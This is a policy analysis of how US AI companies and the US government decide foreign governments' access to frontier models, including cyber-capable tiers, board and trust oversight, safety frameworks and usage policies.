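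No foreign government is known to have been among the first users. OpenAI complained in its announcement that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "global partners", among others, and said it should not become the long-term default. The US government gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

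### Astra and the tiers of Daybreak

OpenAI based its second restriction on its own Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework, the first model to which it had given that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

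OpenAI already gave some customers more access than others through Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity defenders, who had complained that frontier models refused too many of their legitimate requests. In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra's testers brought the number of access levels to four by September.

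| Level of access | What the user gets | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release | Astra without its most advanced cyber features | Ordinary customers |
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Vetted defenders |
| Second Daybreak tier | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks | Some Daybreak members |
| Astra "alpha testers" | Astra's full cyber abilities | The US government, firms in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and others that protect critical infrastructure |

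Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the new Daybreak partners. OpenAI did not limit the programme to American companies, since Sophos is based in England and Accenture is incorporated in Ireland. The partners will use the models to protect their customers, so a foreign ministry that hires one of them may benefit without applying to OpenAI.

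Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the alpha testers. The U.S. government was the only government OpenAI identified. The testers could include a foreign agency, admitted as a body that protects critical infrastructure, but OpenAI has not said so. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how Astra behaved.

### The foreign governments in Daybreak

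OpenAI has been more open about which governments use Daybreak. On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. Later that month it offered the programme to Ukraine, whose incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. In November it described its work for NATO in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The details in the table come mostly from Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026).

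| Recipient | Known use |
| --- | --- |
| NATO's Communications and Information Agency | Protects the networks of NATO's core institutions, using up to 300 billion tokens a month |
| ENISA (EU) | Found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all since fixed |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Defends civilian infrastructure |
| Polish agencies | CERT Polska, the incident response team, found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment with the models' help |
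| ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, and German agencies | Not described |

ENISA and a second EU team also used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. In July, ENISA was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million, NATO's 300 billion tokens would cost only $1.5 million a month. OpenAI has more to gain from becoming NATO's regular supplier. That is not assured, because the agency's general manager said the agency would use what it learns about costs to evaluate competing products.

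OpenAI chose Ukraine, which is not on the reported list of countries with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Of OpenAI's choices, Ukraine is also the hardest to hold to the offer's stated purpose of civilian defence. A Ukrainian ministry that finds a flaw in a common router can repair its own routers, or it can tell the army, which may know of Russian units that use the same router. OpenAI would have difficulty seeing what the ministry did with the finding.

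OpenAI has not named any Gulf state as a recipient, although it signed agreements with Abu Dhabi that November. It also has not said which model each government gets. Its NATO announcement refers to "advanced cybersecurity models", which could mean GPT-5.6-Cyber, Astra or both.

### How voluntary the review is

Officials finished the framework for reviewing new models in early August and told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Critics on the left and right objected. The free-market analyst Adam Thierer called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", and the liberal Center for American Progress uses much the same phrase. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the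 preview of the framework.

Adam Conner argues in the Center's article that Commerce's action against Anthropic turned a voluntary programme into one that companies are afraid to refuse. Law firms writing on Mondaq similarly describe the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

A rough calculation suggests that the threat of an order need not be decisive. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for about 12 days, and Commerce's order against Anthropic lasted 18. If every lost day cost the same, a company should refuse a 12-day delay unless it thought the chance of an 18-day order in response was above two-thirds. But a company can't know in advance that an order would last only 18 days. Switching off a model that customers already use also costs more than launching late, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic, its closest competitor, have to do that.

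Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. He worries about secrecy within the United States, where officials could give one political party a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. The same secrecy would let an administration give one ally's banks access and deny it to another's during a tariff dispute, and the excluded government might never learn why.

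### The rules in December 2026

As of early December, the United States had no formal licensing rule for access to frontier models. The binding rule Commerce issued in November covers chips, not access to models. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), advanced chips already needed a licence in about 40 countries, and the rule added five. WilmerHale notes that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

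The published summaries of the companies' newest promises to the White House do not mention foreign customers either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls this self-regulation in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

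Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced the day after the accord, also began with restricted access. It is unclear whether officials asked for this, or whether any foreign government was among the first users.

Allied states might prefer a standing list of trusted countries whose agencies get new models on the same terms as American agencies. Such a list would ease the fear Emmanuel Macron expressed at the G7 summit in June, that the US government could switch off a model overnight. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, met the G7 leaders there on 17 June, five days after the order against Anthropic. Neither the G7 nor the US government is known to have adopted such a list since.

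One obstacle is that the United States would have to give up some freedom to cut allies off. Another is that treating a country as a single unit is crude, since a government's cybersecurity agency may be much more careful than its telecoms firms. NATO's use of Daybreak is the nearest existing arrangement, but it covers the alliance's own networks and gives its members no guarantees. The Trump administration has had a programme since July 2025 to sell allies packages of American chips, software and models. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios that the abrupt removal of Anthropic's models showed that decision makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)).

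### Who chooses the foreign customers

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating who could use new frontier models. One said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. According to another account in the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the deciding role belonged to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presents the approval requirement as settled, but relies on CNBC's report.

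The official's denial is hard to accept for June, when Commerce attached a list of approved organisations to its letter to Anthropic. Later events have not fully supported CNBC's sources either. Their account left the future of Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing in doubt, but OpenAI expanded Daybreak within a month, and in October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme that it runs itself.

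Every foreign government OpenAI has named is an American ally or partner, so its choice of governments is weaker evidence of independence from the White House than it looks. Cases where a company and the White House wanted different things are more informative. Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as officials asked. It also delayed its April expansion of Mythos access and, after weeks of talks, admitted more organisations than it had first planned. By contrast, Microsoft built a large business selling OpenAI's models to Chinese companies, and Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Washington is not known to have blocked either.

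| What a foreign government wants | Formal US requirement | Who has decided in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model with its full hacking abilities | None published | The company, with officials able to object or ask for a delay |
| Ordinary access to a released model | None, outside sanctions and embargoes | The company, through its country list and terms |
| Weights that anyone can download | None | The company, once, for every country |
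| Advanced chips to run models at home | A licence in about 45 countries | The US government |

The first row is the least certain. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, OpenAI may have needed officials' consent before offering its cyber models to the French or Polish government.

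## Boards, committees and written policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both set up unusual bodies to keep their executives from putting profit ahead of safety. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's board, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Either body could probably stop a sale to a foreign government, but there is no public record of either doing so, and their published rules do not mention such sales. In practice, when the US government leaves the choice of foreign customers to companies, they refuse customers under country lists, ownership rules and usage policies, which their executives can change.

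### Capability thresholds and customer rules

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, while a customer rule depends on who is using it, even if the model is harmless. An example of a capability threshold is in Anthropic's safety policy, which calls for filters and protection against theft if a model could help a science graduate make a chemical weapon, regardless of who the customers are.

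Suppose that in July 2026 the Polish tax office, the Shanghai tax office, and a Singapore software firm wholly owned by a Beijing company each asked Anthropic for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already decided that the model, with its safeguards, was safe enough for the general public, so all three requests would pass the capability test. The Polish tax office would get an account because Poland is on Anthropic's list of supported countries. Anthropic would refuse the Shanghai tax office because Shanghai is not on the list, and the Singapore firm because its Beijing owner puts it in breach of the ownership rule.

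A customer can also meet every customer rule and still get a weaker product. A German hospital, for example, can buy GPT-6 Astra but does not get its full hacking abilities, because the model is rated Critical for cybersecurity.

Capability thresholds and country lists address different risks. A police ministry can sort its citizens' messages with a model far below any capability threshold, so only a customer rule or a usage policy would stop the sale. A country list does not stop a criminal in a permitted country such as Poland from misusing a model.

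### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that used to run everything, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, so OpenAI made commitments to both. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

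- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
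- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a new controlling owner.

None of the 28 clauses mentions foreign customers. OpenAI must notify the state three weeks before moving its headquarters elsewhere, but not before storing a model's weights abroad. The nonprofit must also approve any sale of the company's "material assets", which would probably include an outright sale of OpenAI's technology to a government. Licensing a copy of one model probably would not count, because OpenAI would still have the original.

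The committee is better placed to review a foreign deal, because it oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment". Running a GPT model in an Emirati data centre is deployment, and the risk that somebody steals the weights is clearly a security issue. It is less clear that surveillance by the customer falls under either safety or security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". According to the coalition's earlier update, the attorneys general define the phrase to include everything the committee's members do in that role. If so, the committee could bring a Gulf data centre under the rule by reviewing it, and the directors would then have to ignore the effect on a funding round.

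Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever done this. It is not even public whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is a decent answer to Weissman on model releases, but it offers little evidence about decisions on customers.

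The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone on the nonprofit's staff helps them oversee the company. They could review five large foreign contracts a year, but they could hardly review every ministry that wants an account. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI also agreed that within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors, including Kolter, would sit only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026 Kolter was still the only one. OpenAI had instead added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

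The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research. OpenAI connects the framework to foreign sites in its 2025 security paper, where it promises to check whether a new model is too risky for a particular site. That check covers the building and the model, but not how the government behaves.

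### Anthropic's trust, founders and safety policy

Anthropic described its governance to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. This gives the founders the largest say over the remaining directors, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains.

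The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields that include national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It does not manage daily operations. If the trustees objected to a sale to a foreign army, they could replace most of the directors, and the new directors could order the executives to cancel it. That would be a drastic response to one contract. The threat alone might be enough to stop the sale, but the founders could resist it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

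The two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic has not announced any role for the committee in reviewing doubtful customers, though a committee of two could meet quickly to do so.

Anthropic's main written policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

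1. Models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
2. Models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
3. AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage.
4. Models that could automate, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

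In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and removed the references to cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. Yet Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from most of the world because of the model's hacking ability. The company's most consequential decision about foreign governments therefore fell outside the policy, which offered no guidance on who should get the model.

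The policy mentions states as possible attackers. At the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security strong enough to stop states from stealing weights. Both recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. Its earlier policy had treated that level of security as its own future commitment. The change matters for any copy of Claude that runs abroad, because the host state is best placed to steal the weights.

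The policy does include one customer test. In notes published with the 2024 version, Anthropic (2026) says it will consider a partner's overall trustworthiness and how beneficial its purpose is before loosening safeguards for that partner. A foreign health ministry that studies dangerous viruses might pass, but so might a weapons laboratory posing as such a ministry. Anthropic gives no further detail on how it would tell them apart.

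### Microsoft, Google and Meta

Microsoft has no trust or nonprofit above it. Its lawyers and responsible-AI staff review sensitive sales, and its president, Brad Smith, announces the difficult decisions. Smith said in 2019 that the company had refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of an unnamed country that Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rated "not free". Since cutting off part of the Israeli military's service in 2025, Microsoft has promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts.

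Google's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's, with "critical capability levels" that trigger a review by internal councils. From 2018, Google's AI Principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced both bans with more general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model it judged high-risk, and would stop developing one it judged critical-risk. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so its board could advise him against a release but would struggle to prevent one.

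The table sets these out, together with the customer rules from earlier cases.

| Body or document | Who appoints or writes it | What it can block | Does the buyer's nationality or government status trigger review? | Public record on a foreign sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its existing directors | Sales of the company's material assets; it can also remove company directors | No | None known |
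| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit board | Any model release | No | Two formal delays, with no known link to foreign customers |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Release of a model without adequate safeguards | No | Limited Astra's hacking abilities for customers everywhere |
| OpenAI's principles for government partnerships | OpenAI | A partnership | Yes, for armies, intelligence services and police | None known |
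| Anthropic's trust | Its existing trustees | Nothing directly; it can replace most directors | No | None known |
| Anthropic's board | The trust elects most members and shareholders the rest | Any contract | No | None known |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Unclear since February 2026 | No | None known |
| Anthropic's country list and ownership rule | Anthropic | Accounts and contracts | Yes, by location and ownership | Refused Chinese-owned firms from September 2025 |
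| Microsoft's terms and contract reviews | Microsoft | Contracts and subscriptions | Yes, for national security contracts | Cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025 |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Google | A model release | No | None known |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Meta | A model release | No | None known |

The independent bodies can stop almost anything but have no instruction to consider who the buyer is, and the executives who control the rules about buyers also want the sale.

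### Surveillance, weapons and influence operations

Anthropic's latest usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), it bans weapons development, unauthorised surveillance and election interference. Anthropic also gathered its rules on influence operations into one section, which covers hiding who is behind a message, spreading content through fake accounts, and building tools for such campaigns.

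These bans affect governments differently from private customers. The ban on "unauthorised" surveillance is the weakest, since a state can pass a law authorising its own. Meta's Llama terms have a similar gap. OpenAI's promise not to support mass surveillance of a country's own population is stronger because it applies whatever the local law allows. Anthropic's rule on influence operations is also firm, since it covers fake accounts even when an information ministry runs them. It is probably the easiest of the three to enforce, because the posts appear on public platforms where other people can trace them, while an intelligence agency's phone transcripts stay on its own servers.

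Companies then make exceptions. Anthropic's June 2024 exceptions let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on designing weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking. OpenAI and Meta have also loosened their bans on military use.

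An exception for "legally authorised" foreign intelligence is ambiguous when the customer is a foreign government, because it doesn't specify whose law counts. Americans are foreigners to a French agency, and French law may well authorise it to read their messages. It would be strange for Anthropic to grant a foreign ministry the uses it refused the Pentagon, but no public rule prevents it.

### Whether the criticisms hold

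The complaint that companies publish no criteria for governments has become less true since July 2026, when OpenAI listed the factors it considers. Anthropic publishes which countries it supports but not why. Companies can reasonably answer that governments change, that a fixed score would invite lobbying, and that grading countries in public offends them. The last point is weak, because a country list already grades them in public. Using an outside rating, as Smith did in 2019, would spare a company the grading, but it would be expensive. Microsoft, for example, has invested heavily in the UAE, which Freedom House also rates "not free."

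Executives make nearly all these decisions. This is normal, since boards at most large companies see only the biggest contracts, and directors who meet a few times a year are poorly placed to assess a customer such as a Ukrainian ministry. But a few foreign deals, including a data centre in Abu Dhabi, are big enough for any board to consider. OpenAI's directors may well have discussed that one. If they did, the public has no way of knowing whether they treated it as a safety issue, which determines whether they were allowed to consider the money.

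Companies can also easily rewrite their policies. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. OpenAI has been slower to revise its policy. It promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the text was 17 months old and still had no safeguards for Critical models, although OpenAI had just rated Astra Critical. It had promised an update in August.

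Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but warmed to it. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, and noted that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it implies that outsiders should not rely on such promises when a rival's conduct makes them costly to keep. The same reasoning would justify dropping a rule about which customers to refuse. If OpenAI and Microsoft keep selling to Chinese-owned firms, Anthropic's refusal achieves less and costs it the same.

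Law makes some promises harder to drop. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law and an EU code, and the company risks penalties if it violates the framework. Not For Private Gain calls this framework a watered-down version of the voluntary one. Anthropic did something similar earlier. At both companies, the document that carries penalties is the weaker one. These laws also address catastrophic risks from models, so they offer little help with a surveillance contract.

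Financial incentives remain a concern. Anthropic's shares were trading by the end of November 2026, and OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Anthropic's special shares protect its founders from investors who want more sales, but the founders own large stakes themselves. Dario Amodei holds about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express. At the $99 share price reported in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), they would be worth roughly $24 billion, and each 1% rise in the price would add about $240 million.

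*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises Amodei's reply as a list of decisions that cost Anthropic money, including its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its support for export controls and its delay of Mythos. On 30 November Amodei added another, postponing the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security. These are real costs, and the last came just after the listing, when a company would most want to impress shareholders. But Anthropic chose to bear all of them, and a company that refuses Chinese customers on principle may still find it hard to refuse a rich, friendly one.

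The law on public benefit corporations gives outsiders little help. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people "materially affected" by the company's conduct, which could include a dissident whom a customer spies on. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. For a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough, which a campaign group could buy but the dissident probably could not.

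### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed in September 2026, is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which are for each company to:

1. keep internal controls on its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways;
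2. have an internal team check that the controls work;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check as well;
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and seeing that problems are fixed.

The accord does not cover foreign sales. All four commitments concern how models behave, and customers come up only as people whose trust the companies want to earn. Microsoft and Amazon, which resell other companies' models to governments around the world, did not sign.

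The accord could still affect a foreign sale indirectly. To control a cybersecurity risk, OpenAI vets the people who test Astra's full hacking abilities, so an auditor could check whether the vetting works and might find that OpenAI had admitted a ministry without completing its own checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so an audit might not settle whether those checks were the right ones.

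OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so for them the outside auditor is the bigger change. The accord leaves open the possibility of making its steps law. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force could consider sales to foreign customers if the administration wanted it to.

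### Proposals for outside review

Most proposals for outside review have the same gap as the accord. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei's November post called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed firms, with regulators able to block a release. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The regulators would judge each model once for all customers. The evaluators might do more if their access included sales records, since they could at least see which governments had contracts and whether the company had followed its own rules.

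Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve models above a certain level of capability. A similar rule for customers would be simple to write. It might require board approval for sales to foreign armies, police forces and intelligence services, and for any copy of the weights held abroad. Schools and tax offices, which make up most of the demand but pose little of the danger, would be exempt.

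One of Anthropic's existing rules could serve as a template for government sales. When the company justifies going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks, its board and the trust must both approve the report that makes the argument. Since April 2026 the trust can also request outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. Sellers use the same reasoning about foreign governments when they say the customer would otherwise buy from China, and that claim deserves at least as much scrutiny.

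American arms sales show what review by a government might look like. The president must notify Congress before large sales, normally 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies. Congress can vote to block a sale but has almost never succeeded, so the main benefit of notification is that the sale becomes public while people can still object. AI companies would dislike telling rivals about their customers, and some governments would refuse to buy on those terms. A yearly report on how many foreign security agencies each company had supplied, refused and cut off would reveal much less and need no new law.
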